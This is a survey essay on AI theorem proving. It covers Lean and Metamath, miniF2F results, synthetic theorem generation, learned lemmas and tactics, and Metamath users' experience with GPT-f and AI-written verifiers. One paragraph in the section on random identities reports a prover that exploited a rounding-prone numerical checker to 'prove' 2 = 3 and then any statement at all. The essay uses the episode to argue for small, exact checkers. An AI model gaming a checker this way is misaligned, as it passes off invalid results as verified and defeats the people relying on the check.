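Most researchers who build AI provers now work in Lean. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, traces the approach from GPT-f on Metamath to its Lean successor and later systems, and calls Lean 4 "the focal point of current AI-driven proof methods". Yao credits Lean's single language for programs and proofs, its deep library, and its tools that give other programs access to the state of a proof. The move from Metamath to Lean is therefore weak evidence about tactics, since these features would attract researchers anyway.

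Metamath is now mainly of historical interest. In their survey of AI and formal mathematics, *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) class it as a "minimal proof framework" and describe it as an early target for neural provers. The large recent projects the survey covers use Lean. Anthropic's Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days, and OpenAI released Lean proofs alongside its manuscript on the Navier–Stokes problem.

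Scores on miniF2F have risen a great deal, both with and without learned models. The table gives a selection:

| System | Learned model | Test problems proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed list of Lean tactics (2021) | No | 18.0% |
| GPT-f in Lean (2021) | Yes | 29.2% in 8 attempts |
| Lean's `grind` tactic | No | 32.4% |
| Dafny with empty proofs | No | 38.9% |
| ViaLean (2026) | No | 50.0% |
| NanoProof (2026) | Yes | 50.8% in 16 attempts |
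| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) | Yes | 88.9% in 8,192 attempts |
| MechMath (2026) | Yes | 99.2% |
| Seed-Prover (2025) | Yes | 99.6% |

The scores for `grind` and Dafny come from *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2025). Dafny is a programming language that passes logical claims to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas about numbers and other data can all be true together. `grind` is a single Lean tactic that uses similar methods. With no model to guide it, `grind` proves more of the benchmark than GPT-f did in eight attempts in 2021.

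Bakšys and colleagues translated the problems into Dafny and left the proofs empty. One problem, which Dafny proves without help, is to show that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 have no common factor greater than 1. Seed-Prover's Lean proof follows Euclid's algorithm. It uses `ring` to confirm that 21n + 4 = (7n + 1) + (14n + 3) and 14n + 3 = 1 + 2(7n + 1), and cites library lemmas to remove the multiples until only 1 is left. So even with an almost perfect score, Seed-Prover relies on `ring`, a human-written tactic, for the algebra.

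Dafny doesn't produce the kind of proof Metamath was designed to provide, one that a small kernel can check, so users have to trust the solver and the software around it. Dafny also had human help from Bakšys and colleagues, who wrote 174 library lemmas for the benchmark after looking at which facts the proof attempts needed. With hints from Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight language models they tested, the score reached 62.7 per cent in four attempts.

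*Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted* (Xu, 2026) presents ViaLean, which scores 50.0 per cent in Lean without a learned model. Its search takes candidate steps from nine kinds of move in turn, so the many candidates generated by rewriting don't crowd out the others. It also detects when different routes lead to the same goal and looks a few steps ahead before choosing. Tactics from Lean's library then close the goals it reaches. Xu reports a score only for the complete system, so it isn't clear how much comes from the search and how much from the tactics.

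ViaLean does about as well as NanoProof, a small neural prover that Kripner and Straka (2026) trained from scratch on mathematical text, human proofs and proofs it found itself. Human-designed search and tactics alone can therefore prove half of miniF2F.

Larger systems now solve nearly every problem in the benchmark. A score of 99.6 per cent leaves one problem unsolved, and *MechMath* (2026) reports solving 242 of 244. These scores depend on far more computation than GPT-f had. *MechMath* limits its system to 512 language model calls per problem, while HILBERT, an earlier system with the same score, made as many as 11,300. Jiang and colleagues warn that published scores are not a controlled ranking, because Lean versions, search budgets and retry rules differ.

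The benchmark also does little to distinguish between provers with smaller budgets. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) compared four models, which all solved the same 83.2 per cent of the problems and all failed on another 9 per cent. Their results differed more often on altered versions of the problems, and they failed on some whose originals they had solved.

### Taking tactics away from a current prover

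None of these newer scores comes from Metamath, and there appears to be no published test of a current Lean prover on miniF2F with high-level tactics forbidden. The ban would be simple to enforce by rejecting any proof that calls `nlinarith`, `ring`, `grind` or another listed tactic. A fair test would also require training the model under this restriction and allowing longer proofs.

Human-written automation can prove about a third of the benchmark without a learned model: `grind` alone proves 79 of the 244 problems. But a model might well be able to prove many of those 79 without `grind`, so we can't infer from this figure how much a strong prover would lose without tactics.

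Nazrin comes closest to a modern prover without high-level tactics, but Aniva and colleagues tested it on theorems from Lean's libraries, not on miniF2F. On their Mathlib sample, it proved some theorems that Aesop could not prove within the same 15-second limit, and some that `grind` could not. Nazrin is a tiny network trained from scratch, so its results are weak evidence of how a large language model would perform under the same restriction.

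The 2021 experiment is also a poor basis for predicting how such a model would do, because the chance of completing a long proof depends heavily on how reliable each step is. At 90 per cent per step, the simple calculation above makes a 2.5-step proof more than six times as likely to succeed as a 20.3-step proof. At 99.9 per cent, the success rates are nearly equal, at 99.8 and 98 per cent, and the 292-step division succeeds about three times in four. For a sufficiently reliable model, the main effect of working without tactics in Metamath might therefore be much longer proofs, with few theorems lost.

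## Learning to prove from axioms or machine-made proofs

A model reliable enough to work without tactics would probably owe that reliability to human proofs and text. Removing those as well creates a problem at the start of training. Lample and colleagues say that an untrained network would never produce a valid Metamath step. This is easy to believe of a network like theirs, which writes each step as text, because random text almost never contains the label of a real theorem followed by well-formed expressions.

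But the difficulty depends on the software around the network. Holophrasm ranks only theorems whose conclusions already fit the goal, so even a random ranking yields many valid steps. When Wang and Deng ran Holophrasm without training the networks that choose its steps, it still proved 219 of 2,720 test theorems, or 8 per cent.

### Synthetic theorems for Metamath

Wang and Deng wanted a supply of proofs that didn't depend on volunteers. Their generator, MetaGen, works forward from known facts. It keeps a stock of proof trees, each showing that certain hypotheses imply a conclusion, and extends the stock as follows:

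1. It picks a theorem from set.mm, favouring those that the available proofs cite often.
2. For each hypothesis of that theorem, a relevance network chooses a tree whose conclusion has the right form. Matching the two fixes the substitutions for the variables in the hypothesis.
3. A substitution network writes an expression for any variable that occurs only in the theorem's conclusion.
4. The program joins the chosen trees to the new step and adds the result to the stock.

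For example, suppose a new step shows that x² = 1 and x > 0 imply x = 1, and the stock contains a proof that x³ > 0 implies x > 0. Joining the two proves that x² = 1 and x³ > 0 imply x = 1.

A generator that works forward doesn't have to invent P in modus ponens, because it starts from P and P → Q and derives Q. It may still have to invent an expression in the third operation, but any well-formed choice gives a valid theorem, and the generator, unlike a prover, doesn't have to reach a particular statement.

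The drawback is that many valid theorems are worthless. If a theorem's hypotheses include 1 = 2, anything follows. MetaGen therefore accepts a new hypothesis only if the same expression already occurs in an existing proof tree. Joining trees can still combine conflicting hypotheses, such as x = 5 and x² = 1. Wang and Deng note that detecting every such conflict can be as hard as theorem proving.

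MetaGen has several versions. One makes its choices at random, and another imitates human proofs. Two more, for the case where only human theorem statements are available, were trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for generating theorems that resemble human ones. The better of these two scored the resemblance with a second network, trained to tell human theorems from synthetic ones. The table shows how many test theorems Holophrasm proved after training on different mixtures of data.

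| Human proofs | Synthetic theorems with proofs | Test theorems proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 219 |
| None | 300,000, random generator | 346 |
| None | 300,000, generator trained on human statements | 357 |
| 2,179 | None | 454 |
| 2,179 | 1 million, generator trained on human proofs | 472 |
| 4,358 | None | 476 |
| 21,786 | None | 557 |
| 21,786 | 10 million, generator trained on human proofs | 600 |

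When trained without human proofs, Holophrasm reached 64 per cent of the score it got with all of them. Most of the improvement over the untrained networks came from training on randomly generated theorems, and making the theorems resemble human ones added only 11 to the score. Still, 2,179 human proofs helped far more than 300,000 synthetic ones.

The 357 proofs also relied heavily on human work. MetaGen's steps can cite only theorems from the human-written library set.mm, not theorems it generated itself. Wang and Deng tested a simpler prover that learned from no proofs. It chose theorems by the symbols they shared with the goal and wrote substitutions with a language model trained on human theorem statements. It proved 312 theorems, so the synthetic proofs added at most 45 to what crude statistics about human statements could achieve. Wang and Deng say they trained Holophrasm's third network,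 which judges whether a goal looks provable, only on human proofs. They don't seem to say what they did with it in the runs labelled as using no human proofs, so those runs may have had some help from human proofs.

Other papers give different scores for this prover, mostly because they refer to different versions. The 600 theorems are 22.06 per cent of the test set. Before Wang and Deng removed trivial steps from part of the training data, the prover proved 574, or 21.1 per cent. Polu and Sutskever report 21.16 per cent, so they probably used an earlier result close to this one. Without synthetic theorems, the score is 557, or 20.48 per cent, which matches the Holophrasm baseline that Lin and colleagues report. Wang and Deng believe Whalen's original score of 388 is lower mainly because their version runs faster on GPUs and so searches more within the five-minute limit. They also doubled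 the size of some of the networks' layers.

### Random identities

Lample and colleagues went further in their own environment, Equations, where the only statements are equalities and inequalities between expressions such as cos(x) + 1. No human proofs existed for it. People wrote 219 rules, including A + B = B + A and the formula for cos(A + B), and a program generated theorems from them. The simplest method starts with a random expression and applies random rules to it. The theorem is that the first and last expressions are equal, and the sequence of rules is its proof. A second method builds a large network of facts, each of which follows from others by a rule.

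The model, pretrained on mathematics papers from arXiv, soon solved every theorem of this kind. It did much worse on 160 identities that people had chosen, such as sin(2x) = 2 sin(x) cos(x). It never proved more than 36 per cent of them, however many attempts it made. When it also trained on the proofs it found while attempting the identities, it eventually proved 91.3 per cent of them at least once.

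These proofs take work because the rules are so elementary. They don't include cos²(x) + sin²(x) = 1, for instance. One way to prove it is to write 1 as cos(0) and 0 as x + (−x). The formula for cos(A + B) then gives cos(x)cos(−x) − sin(x)sin(−x), and the rules for −x turn this into cos²(x) + sin²(x). The prover has to find the step that replaces 0 with x + (−x), much as a Metamath prover has to generate an expression for an unconstrained variable. Even (x − y) − (x + y) + 2y = 0, which a tactic such as `ring` would prove in one call, takes 22 steps. The system's first proof of sin(2π + x) = sin(x) had 353 steps, and it later found one with 69.

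Online training taught the model a great deal that the random theorems had not. But the 91.3 per cent, like the 82.6 per cent on Metamath, comes from problems the model had practised on, so it doesn't show how well the model would do on new ones. Training on only the shortest proofs again worked better than training on all of them, and in a smaller experiment it raised the score from 40.6 to 78.1 per cent. The designers' preference for short proofs is reasonable, but it is still a human contribution to the training.

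An early version of Equations checked statements without variables by approximate arithmetic, and the model exploited this to prove 2 = 3. It applied the exponential function to both sides twice, negated them and applied the exponential once more. Both sides were then so close to zero that the computer rounded them to 0 and accepted the equation. With tricks like this the model could prove any statement, until Lample and colleagues limited the numerical check to exact arithmetic with fractions. A prover that learns from its own successes will also learn to exploit errors in the checker, which is a good reason to train it with a checker as small as Metamath's.

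### MINIMO

In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Poesia, Broman and colleagues also removed the human practice problems and pretraining. Their system, MINIMO, starts with the axioms of a subject and a small language model with random weights. The model both proposes conjectures and guides the search for their proofs.

MINIMO gets past the initial obstacle by using a program to restrict what the model can write. It works in Peano, a small type-theoretic proof system, and the program uses the types to list the symbols that may come next. Where a number has to follow, for example, the model can write only an expression that denotes a number. Even a model with random weights therefore produces well-formed conjectures, though many are false. During proof search, Peano provides a finite list of valid actions, and the model only has to rank them.

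Each round of training has four parts:

1. The model writes 200 conjectures, aiming for ones that are hard to prove.
2. A tree search tries to prove each of them, expanding up to 1,000 positions.
3. The program grades the proved statements by how probable the model considered the proof. The least probable 10 per cent count as hard, the most probable half as trivial, and the rest as easy.
4. The model trains on the proofs, and on the statements together with their grades, so that it can later respond to a request for a hard conjecture.

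The system generates its own reward for finding problems at the edge of its ability, without anyone specifying which problems matter. Reinforcement learning researchers call this intrinsic motivation.

Early on, MINIMO proved only 10 to 20 per cent of its conjectures. To learn from the failures too, Poesia and colleagues used hindsight relabelling, which treats whatever a search did prove as if it had been the goal. A search that fails to prove 2 + 1 = 0 may still prove 2 + 1 = 3, which gives the model a true statement and its proof. One search can yield hundreds of these. Without relabelling, the conjectures MINIMO could prove became easy, and in arithmetic it often added needless assumptions to 0 = 0.

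Poesia and colleagues trained separate models on propositional logic, arithmetic and groups (abelian groups, since the axioms include commutativity). After five rounds, the longest proofs had grown from 5 to 11 steps in logic, from 4 to 7 in arithmetic and from 4 to 9 in groups. The models also improved on human-written theorems that were not used in training, which came from a list of basic logical laws in Stephen Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics* and ten levels of the Natural Number Game that need no earlier lemmas. Some of the levels are very easy, and one only requires proving that xy + z equals itself. The hardest theorem the arithmetic model proved was probably succ(n) + m = succ(n + m), which needs induction on m. Only the final model proved it, using 12 steps in the inductive case, where a human proof uses 7.

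MINIMO starts from slightly more than the axioms, although Poesia and colleagues describe it as starting from nothing else. The axiom files also contain hints about how to use each rule. One marks induction to be applied backward from the goal, and another marks the equation n + 0 = n to be applied forward wherever n + 0 appears. These hints provide a small amount of human proof strategy, and most Metamath provers got nothing similar. The proof of the succ theorem also uses rewriting and the symmetry of equality, which are not among the listed axioms, so Peano evidently supplies them.

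A more serious limitation is that MINIMO never adds a theorem to its library. Every proof starts from the axioms, with no lemmas to shorten it. The model made its conjectures harder mostly by making them longer. In group theory, where e is the identity, the conjecture with the longest proof was "if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))". It is true and takes nine steps to prove, but it is of no interest to mathematicians.

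### A library grown from three axioms

Two later systems keep the theorems they find. The first, by Kasriel and colleagues (2025), reuses theorems it has discovered from axioms and has a language model judge whether they look useful. Ota, Osa and Harada describe the second in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026), where they investigate whether such theorems actually help to prove others.

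Their system uses ax-1, ax-2, a third axiom about negation, and modus ponens. These are also set.mm's axioms for propositional logic, and the system builds proofs on a stack, as Metamath's checker does. Each step either pushes one of the three axioms onto the stack or applies modus ponens to the top two entries, so there are four possible actions. Unification computes the most general result, as in Metamath Solitaire, so the network never has to generate a formula.

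In this system φ → φ takes five actions:

| Action | New top of the stack |
| --- | --- |
| Push ax-1 | A → (B → A) |
| Push ax-1 | A → (B → A) |
| Push ax-2 | (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)) |
| Modus ponens | (A → B) → (A → A) |
| Modus ponens | A → A |

The first use of modus ponens combines ax-2 with the ax-1 below it, which forces C to be the same as A. The second needs a proof of A → B, and the remaining ax-1 supplies one with B := (D → A). There are only 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of five actions, so a random search will soon find this one.

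Each attempt can have at most seven actions, which allows four axioms and three uses of modus ponens. Whenever the stack holds a single formula, that formula is a theorem, and a transformer learns to repeat the actions that led to it. After 25 rounds, the program selects some theorems as lemmas, and the next generation can push a lemma with one action. Seven actions can then represent much longer proofs, because each of the four formulas can be a lemma that has already been proved.

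Ota and colleagues use two criteria to select lemmas. The program first discards any theorem that is a special case of another, so it keeps A → A and drops (A → B) → (A → B). It then favors theorems that the network often fails to prove again. A theorem proved in m of n attempts scores (m + 1)/(n + 2), and low scores come first. Six generations produced 38 lemmas and tens of thousands of other theorems.

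The discoveries covered 9 of the 30 theorems in Kleene's list. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, proved about 7 at its highest reasoning setting when it had to work in the same axiom system. The comparison isn't very fair to GPT-5, which had one try per problem, and Ota and colleagues don't claim that their system is the better prover. (MINIMO's results on Kleene's theorems aren't comparable either, because its version of logic has convenient separate rules for "and", "or" and "not".)

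GPT-5 proved more of the theorems when Ota and colleagues put the 38 lemmas in its prompt. For example, it had failed to prove A → (¬A → B), but succeeded using two of the lemmas. One was ¬A → (A → B), which any logician would recognise. The other was (A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C))), which is ax-2 with an unrelated assumption D added. Hardly anyone would think it worth listing as a theorem, but it was useful here. So machines can find useful lemmas without human examples, at least in propositional logic. Ota and colleagues have not yet tried arithmetic or set theory.

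### Lemmas and tactics learned from people

The experiments on set.mm itself rely more on human judgment. *REFACTOR* trains a network to find theorems inside proofs. It makes each exercise by taking a human proof that cites a theorem and replacing the citation with that theorem's own proof. The network has to mark the inserted part. It marked exactly the right part 19.6 per cent of the time on theorems that were never targets in training, compared with 1.7 per cent for a method that looks for frequently repeated patterns.

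About 7 per cent of the network's wrong answers on the test set were still valid theorems. *REFACTOR* collected 1,923 new theorems from such answers and from the original library. Only 16 came from the library's unexpanded proofs, perhaps because people had already organised those proofs well. After a program rewrote set.mm to use the new theorems, those 16 were cited 734 times each on average. Holophrasm proved 632 test theorems after training on the rewritten library, compared with 557 before and 600 with MetaGen's synthetic theorems. Machine-made lemmas can improve a library that people have maintained for years, although the network learned what a lemma should look like from thousands of human choices.

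Lin and colleagues' ATG benchmark for generating theorems builds human judgment into the scoring. It uses about 2,000 theorems of propositional logic from set.mm. A generator gets the axioms and must produce theorems that shorten the proofs of harder ones. The generator's score is the average number of steps saved, minus the number of theorems generated, so it can't score well by producing everything. In one example, the lemma "from ¬φ infer φ → ψ" cuts a proof from seven steps to four.

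The score counts a generated theorem as helpful only if it is already in set.mm or matches part of the human proof. A lemma that made a completely different proof possible would not count. A second measure is the share of generated theorems that people had also written. Training data from Lin and colleagues' generator, which combines tree search with the language model GPT-2, raised Holophrasm's score from 20.48 to 23.79 per cent and GPT-f's from 30.94 to 33.53 per cent.

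Machines can also write tactics. *A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language Models* (Fang, Yao and Xiong, 2026) presents LLM2LTAC, which does this for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, reads human proofs of 11,725 theorems from Rocq's standard library. It explains each step in English, describes a general strategy and writes that strategy as a tactic. For example, from a three-step proof about binary numbers, it derived a tactic that starts an induction on a number, list or other recursive object, simplifies the cases and tries to close them by reasoning about equality.

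The program discards a tactic if Rocq rejects it and the model can't repair it, or if it has no effect on any goal in a separate library. This test is lenient because a tactic can change a goal without bringing it closer to a proof. Fang and colleagues added the remaining tactics to CoqHammer, a prover that doesn't use a language model, and tested it on 6,199 theorems from four other projects. It proved 23.87 per cent more of them than before. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, proved 9.90 per cent more with the improved CoqHammer than with the ordinary one, and used about a tenth fewer tokens.

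LLM2LTAC automates the writing of tactics, which programmers usually do, but the tactics are based on human proofs and the language model's training text. Someone who avoided Lean's tactics to exclude human know-how would have the same reason to avoid LLM2LTAC's.

### Who decides what is interesting

All these systems need some way to decide which theorems or tactics to keep, and people supplied it each time, along with the rules and the tests:

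| System | Rules and library | Human proofs and text | What it favours | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaGen, without human proofs | Axioms, grammar and theorems of set.mm | Theorem statements | Likeness to human theorems | set.mm |
| Equations | 219 rules | arXiv papers and 160 identities | Short proofs | The same identities |
| MINIMO | Axioms, with hints about their use | None | Statements it can only just prove | Kleene's list and the Natural Number Game |
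| Ota and colleagues' system | Three axioms, modus ponens and unification | None | General theorems that are hard to prove again | Kleene's list |
| *REFACTOR* | set.mm | Proofs in set.mm | Likeness to human lemmas | set.mm |
| Lin and colleagues' generator | Propositional logic from set.mm | Proofs in set.mm and GPT-2's training text | Theorems that shorten human proofs | set.mm |
| LLM2LTAC | Rocq, its tactics and its library | Library proofs and DeepSeek's training text | Tactics that affect goals elsewhere | Four software projects |

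Only MINIMO and the system by Ota and colleagues learned without human proofs, text or practice problems. Both still depend on their designers' idea of a good theorem. Those ideas contain far less mathematics than a library does, but they have a large effect because nearly all true statements are useless. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) illustrates this by joining known facts in pairs with "and". Starting from ten facts, this produces roughly a hundred useless new ones, then ten thousand, then a hundred million.

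Difficulty alone is a poor guide, as MINIMO's conjecture about groups shows. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, describe how conjectures also become artificially complicated and stop being fundamental in larger systems where one language model writes conjectures for another to prove. They treat theorems as points in a network, with links between those of similar meaning. They prove that if the network is well connected, a conjecturer that moves through it at random is enough to make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. To make the conjectures more worthwhile, they propose rewarding variety. This may stop a system from producing endless versions of one fact, but someone still has to decide which theorems count as similar.

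Barkeshli and colleagues expect more of an autonomous mathematician. Their ten criteria include picking out a few results as its discoveries, giving reasons for the choice, and proposing new definitions. None of the systems in the table introduces definitions. Ota and colleagues' system can discover that a formula is useful as a lemma, but it cannot name a recurring expression and then study it, as people did with prime numbers and groups.

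## What Metamath's users report about working with AI

The volunteers who maintain set.mm also have to decide which theorems and proofs to keep, and since 2020 AI has produced some of the proofs they consider. Most of the evidence about how this has gone is in posts to the Metamath mailing list. A post can show that an AI produced something at least once, and that people who know the library found it useful or faulty. But we can't estimate from these posts how often the same tool would succeed, because users rarely count their failed attempts and nobody in these threads compared working with and without the tool.

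### GPT-f's shorter proofs

In 2020 GPT-f, OpenAI's prover for set.mm, contributed 23 shortened proofs to the library. Polu (2020) announced the first batch in *Deep Learning powered proof shortening* and explained that the developers had found the proofs while testing GPT-f. They regularly ran it on theorems held out from its training, giving it only the statements, and noticed that some of its proofs were shorter than the human ones. Polu and Sutskever checked that the shorter proofs needed no additional axioms.

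Users were impressed, partly because they had recently run their own shortening program over the whole library. Alexander van der Vekens, who had written four of the original proofs as a beginner, found that GPT-f had cut their main steps from 33 to 16, from 16 to 10, from 12 to 7 and from 5 to 3. Most of each reduction came from citing one particular library theorem. Another contributor, Jim Kingdon, mentioned a similar case in which a human proof didn't use an obvious lemma, perhaps because the lemma didn't exist when the proof was written. GPT-f's advantage therefore came at least partly from making better use of the current library, which people had written.

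In *Why would proof shortening be useful?*, Klooster (2020) worried that shortened proofs would be correct but no longer communicate anything. Megill replied that shorter proofs had almost always been easier to read. Carneiro thought GPT-f's proofs were very unlikely to be harder to understand than the originals, because machine learning "thinks like a human" and picks up people's heuristics and styles. If Carneiro is right, the readability that users praised is a sign of human influence.

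### One proof in detail

In the theorem intss, A and B are collections of sets, and if A ⊆ B then ∩B ⊆ ∩A. The intersection ∩A contains whatever belongs to every set in A. For example, if A consists of {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3}, then ∩A = {2, 3}. Adding the set {3, 4} gives a larger collection B with a smaller intersection, {3}.

Two sister libraries, the Intuitionistic Logic Explorer (*intss*) and the New Foundations Explorer (*Theorem intss*), have a ten-step proof credited to Megill and dated 1999. It fits the description by Richard Penner, another contributor, of the proof GPT-f replaced. The proof first translates everything into statements about elements. A ⊆ B becomes "for all y, if y ∈ A then y ∈ B", and x ∈ ∩B becomes "for all y, if y ∈ B then x ∈ y". The proof then uses logic about implications to show that x ∈ ∩A, and the last steps translate the result back into a statement about sets.

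GPT-f's proof, which Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem intss* credits to OpenAI, has five steps:

| Step | Cites | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ssralv | A ⊆ B → (∀x ∈ B y ∈ x → ∀x ∈ A y ∈ x) |
| 2 | ss2abdv, on step 1 | A ⊆ B → {y ∣ ∀x ∈ B y ∈ x} ⊆ {y ∣ ∀x ∈ A y ∈ x} |
| 3 | dfint2 | ∩B = {y ∣ ∀x ∈ B y ∈ x} |
| 4 | dfint2 | ∩A = {y ∣ ∀x ∈ A y ∈ x} |
| 5 | 3sstr4g, on steps 2, 3 and 4 | A ⊆ B → ∩B ⊆ ∩A |

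Step 1 is the statement that if y belongs to every set in B, it belongs to every set in A. Step 2 turns this implication into an inclusion between two sets, and the remaining steps replace those sets with ∩B and ∩A.

GPT-f searches backward, so it started with step 5. The lemma 3sstr4g infers S ⊆ T from U ⊆ V, S = U and T = V, all under a common assumption where needed. The goal fixes S and T but not U and V, so GPT-f had to generate U and V, which are the two expressions in braces. It may have memorized them, since they are the right-hand side of dfint2.

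Penner preferred the new proof because it treats A and B alike and no longer mentions the class of all sets. Penner also said that one general way to shorten a proof is to use "more powerful tools", which here were ssralv and the other lemmas, all of which people had added to set.mm.

Polu and Sutskever quote three comments from users in their paper, all favourable. The mailing list also records less flattering results. A day after the announcement, a user named Benoît shortened one of GPT-f's proofs further, from 67 bytes to 45. GPT-f also failed on both theorems Benoît asked it to try. One proof was probably too long for it. The other relies on a lemma that hardly any other proof cites, and Polu explained that if GPT-f doesn't recall such a lemma exactly, it in effect has to prove the lemma again.

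### Valid proofs that users refused

Polu (2020), in *More proof shortenings from OpenAI's models*, posted a second collection in July, limited to proofs at most half as long as the originals. The developers had not checked each one for suitability, and users objected to several:

- The proofs of elsb4 and reuan required certain variables to be distinct, which the original theorems did not. Accepting them would have meant weakening the theorems.
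- The proof that 1 is a real number cited the definition of 1 from the construction of the complex numbers. Contributors want later proofs to cite only the restated laws of arithmetic, so that someone could replace the construction.
- The proof of suppss2f cited an obsolete version of another theorem.

Metamath's logic allows the last two proofs, but they break a convention against using theorems whose comments in set.mm include "New usage is discouraged." Proof assistants such as mmj2 ignore these theorems, and Megill recommended that GPT-f do the same, which would have added another human judgment to the prover.

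Contributors adopted seven of the July proofs, apparently in addition to the 23. One of these shortened the proof of dvtanlem from 247 steps to 14. The search also revealed that one theorem in the library duplicated another, and that a third was unnecessary, which contributors then removed.

### GPT-f as an assistant

In *OpenAI Proof Assistant for Metamath*, Polu (2020) also invited users to try an online tool in which a person builds a proof and GPT-f suggests steps. Polu and Sutskever, its developers, report using it to formalise more than 200 theorems and exercises, including a problem from the 1972 International Mathematical Olympiad, but they don't say how many of the steps people had to supply. They found the tool useful for tedious low-level steps and for adapting library theorems to the form a user needed. Its mistakes were usually wrong substitutions into the right theorem, which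 a person could often correct easily.

The first proof published with GPT-f's help seems to be Thierry Arnoux's proof of gsummptres. Arnoux filled in the first and less trivial step by hand, then found GPT-f's suggestions quite good. On one practice problem, Polu also had to enter the first step, an application of transitivity, because the model made no useful progress without it. Polu said the models were still weak at basic algebra. In these cases the person supplied the first step and GPT-f filled in routine ones, much as tactics do for Lean users.

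GPT-f could also surprise people. In *A < B -> A and B are real*, Jon P (2020) describes how it proved that if A < B, then A and B are both extended real numbers (the real numbers together with plus and minus infinity). Jon P had been stating this as a separate assumption, overlooking that it follows from the human-written definition of < in set.mm, which GPT-f used. That definition relates only extended real numbers, so A < B can't hold for anything else.

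In 2023 Jon P told a newcomer that OpenAI had reportedly closed the assistant for lack of use and that the team had moved on to Lean.

### Wheeler's proposals

Newer language models revived interest in the idea. In *Speculations on how to help machine learning systems generate metamath proofs* (2023), David Wheeler, who wrote the Metamath manual with Megill, suggests several ways to use these models, which he presents as hypotheses to test. Three of his suggestions would each bring back a different kind of human design.

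Wheeler would start from a pretrained model, which, like GPT-f, brings in the human text it has read.

Another proposal is to generate synthetic examples. For instance, a program could substitute formulas for the variables in modus ponens to produce any number of true statements. This adds little mathematical knowledge, because the examples mostly teach the model what substitution does. Still, somebody has to choose which theorems to use and which expressions to insert, and generating useful exercises would require choosing them more carefully.

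Wheeler also suggests giving the model ready-made tools for common cases, such as a numerical calculator that produces proofs or a SAT solver, which decides whether a logical formula can be true. Wheeler says such tools "might make hard tasks trivial". They would effectively be tactics, so a prover that called them would lose the main thing that distinguishes Metamath from Lean.

*Automated Theorem Proving for Metamath* (Carneiro, Brown and Urban, 2023) presents a tool of this type, the first hammer for Metamath. A hammer translates a goal into the language of general-purpose automated provers and converts any proof they find back into the original system. The provers could prove 68 per cent of the Metamath problems, but, as with Canonical and Nazrin, somebody had already picked out the relevant theorems, in this case whoever wrote the human proof.

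Wheeler also suggested presenting proofs to a model differently, by writing them backward from the goal, showing the formula each step produces, and replacing step numbers with relative references. Jon P proposed adding an English sentence between steps, such as "We can apply theorem oveq2i to step 50". Such sentences would help only a model that had already learned English from people.

In August 2023 Wheeler had not yet had a chance to work on AI for Metamath. *AI Generative Pretrained Transformer model for Metamath* (Hale, 2025) describes a small experiment without pretraining, in which Hale took a teaching program that learns to imitate Shakespeare and gave it Metamath text instead. In the example Hale posted, the model draws the right conclusion from a statement and two implications, which takes two uses of modus ponens. Hale calls the experiment a proof of concept and reports no success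 rate.

### General-purpose models and ProofScaffold

The mailing list's reports of chatbots writing Metamath proofs are anecdotes about single attempts. In 2023 Jon P asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to prove 5 + 2 = 7. Bard listed dozens of supposed axioms about numbers, and its answer broke off before it proved anything.

Yuan (2026), in *Introducing ProofScaffold*, blames part of the difficulty on the library's format. When Yuan's team gave language models all of set.mm, a single 48 MB file, the models cited imports that didn't exist and their proof searches became noisy. ProofScaffold therefore splits the library into packages, each of which declares what it depends on and which of its contents other packages may use. This prevents a model working without the axiom of choice from using it by accident. Users write proofs in Python, and the software assembles everything into one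 ordinary Metamath file for a standard verifier to check.

The Python layer plays no part in checking whether a proof is valid. But it writes the file that the verifier reads, so somebody still has to make sure that the file states the intended theorem and contains no extra axioms.

A user named Glauco gave Google's Gemini the project's introductory file and asked for a proof of mp2, which infers χ from φ, ψ and φ → (ψ → χ). Gemini applied modus ponens twice. Yuan confirmed that the structure was right, but had not yet released the packages needed to check the code. After Yuan published them later that day, Glauco successfully ran one of the project's own proofs, but neither reports checking Gemini's. The theorem is also far too easy to be much of a test for a model from 2026.

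In Gemini's code, each use of modus ponens names two earlier lines but no substitutions, so the Python layer has to work those out, which makes it a small elaborator. The packages are another human contribution, because people decide where to divide the library and what each part exposes. Yuan expects them to serve as a curriculum that leads a model from axioms to theorems. The announcement gives no measurements of whether any of this improves a model's proofs.

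### When verifiers disagree

Users have also asked AI to write the checker itself. Goertzel (2025), in *Codex wrote an MM verifier in Go pretty easily*, reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced a Metamath verifier in about 40 to 60 minutes. It seemed to pass Wheeler's test suite. Matthew House then read the code and listed 19 faults, three of which allowed a proof of any statement whatever:

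- A theorem could cite itself as its own proof.
- A proof could use another theorem's hypothesis as though someone had proved it.
- A substitution could replace a variable with an expression of the wrong kind, such as a set where the theorem needs a formula.

Most of the other faults were in how the program read the file. For example, it accepted characters that Metamath forbids, and it didn't detect when two theorems had the same label.

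Verifiers written by people also give different results. House found that mmverify.py, the short Python verifier that ProofScaffold uses by default, also let proofs use other theorems' hypotheses. Goertzel, with help from GPT-5, found four more departures from the specification. For instance, mmverify.py accepted a disjoint-variable condition that named the same variable twice, and it could not handle a file containing an unfinished proof. Metamath's original program, metamath-exe, treats these cases differently.

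*AI-written Metamath verifier take II* (Goertzel, May 2026) announced a "plausibly correct" successor. Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code had completed a verifier that Carneiro had begun in Lean, along with Lean proofs that the program does what a formal description of Metamath requires. Goertzel had also asked coding agents to go through the specification and write a test for each claim, which yielded about 70 new tests, most written by AI. The verifier has separate modes to match two established verifiers, metamath-exe and metamath-knife, because they interpret the specification differently. Goertzel calls the differences conservative but doesn't list them.

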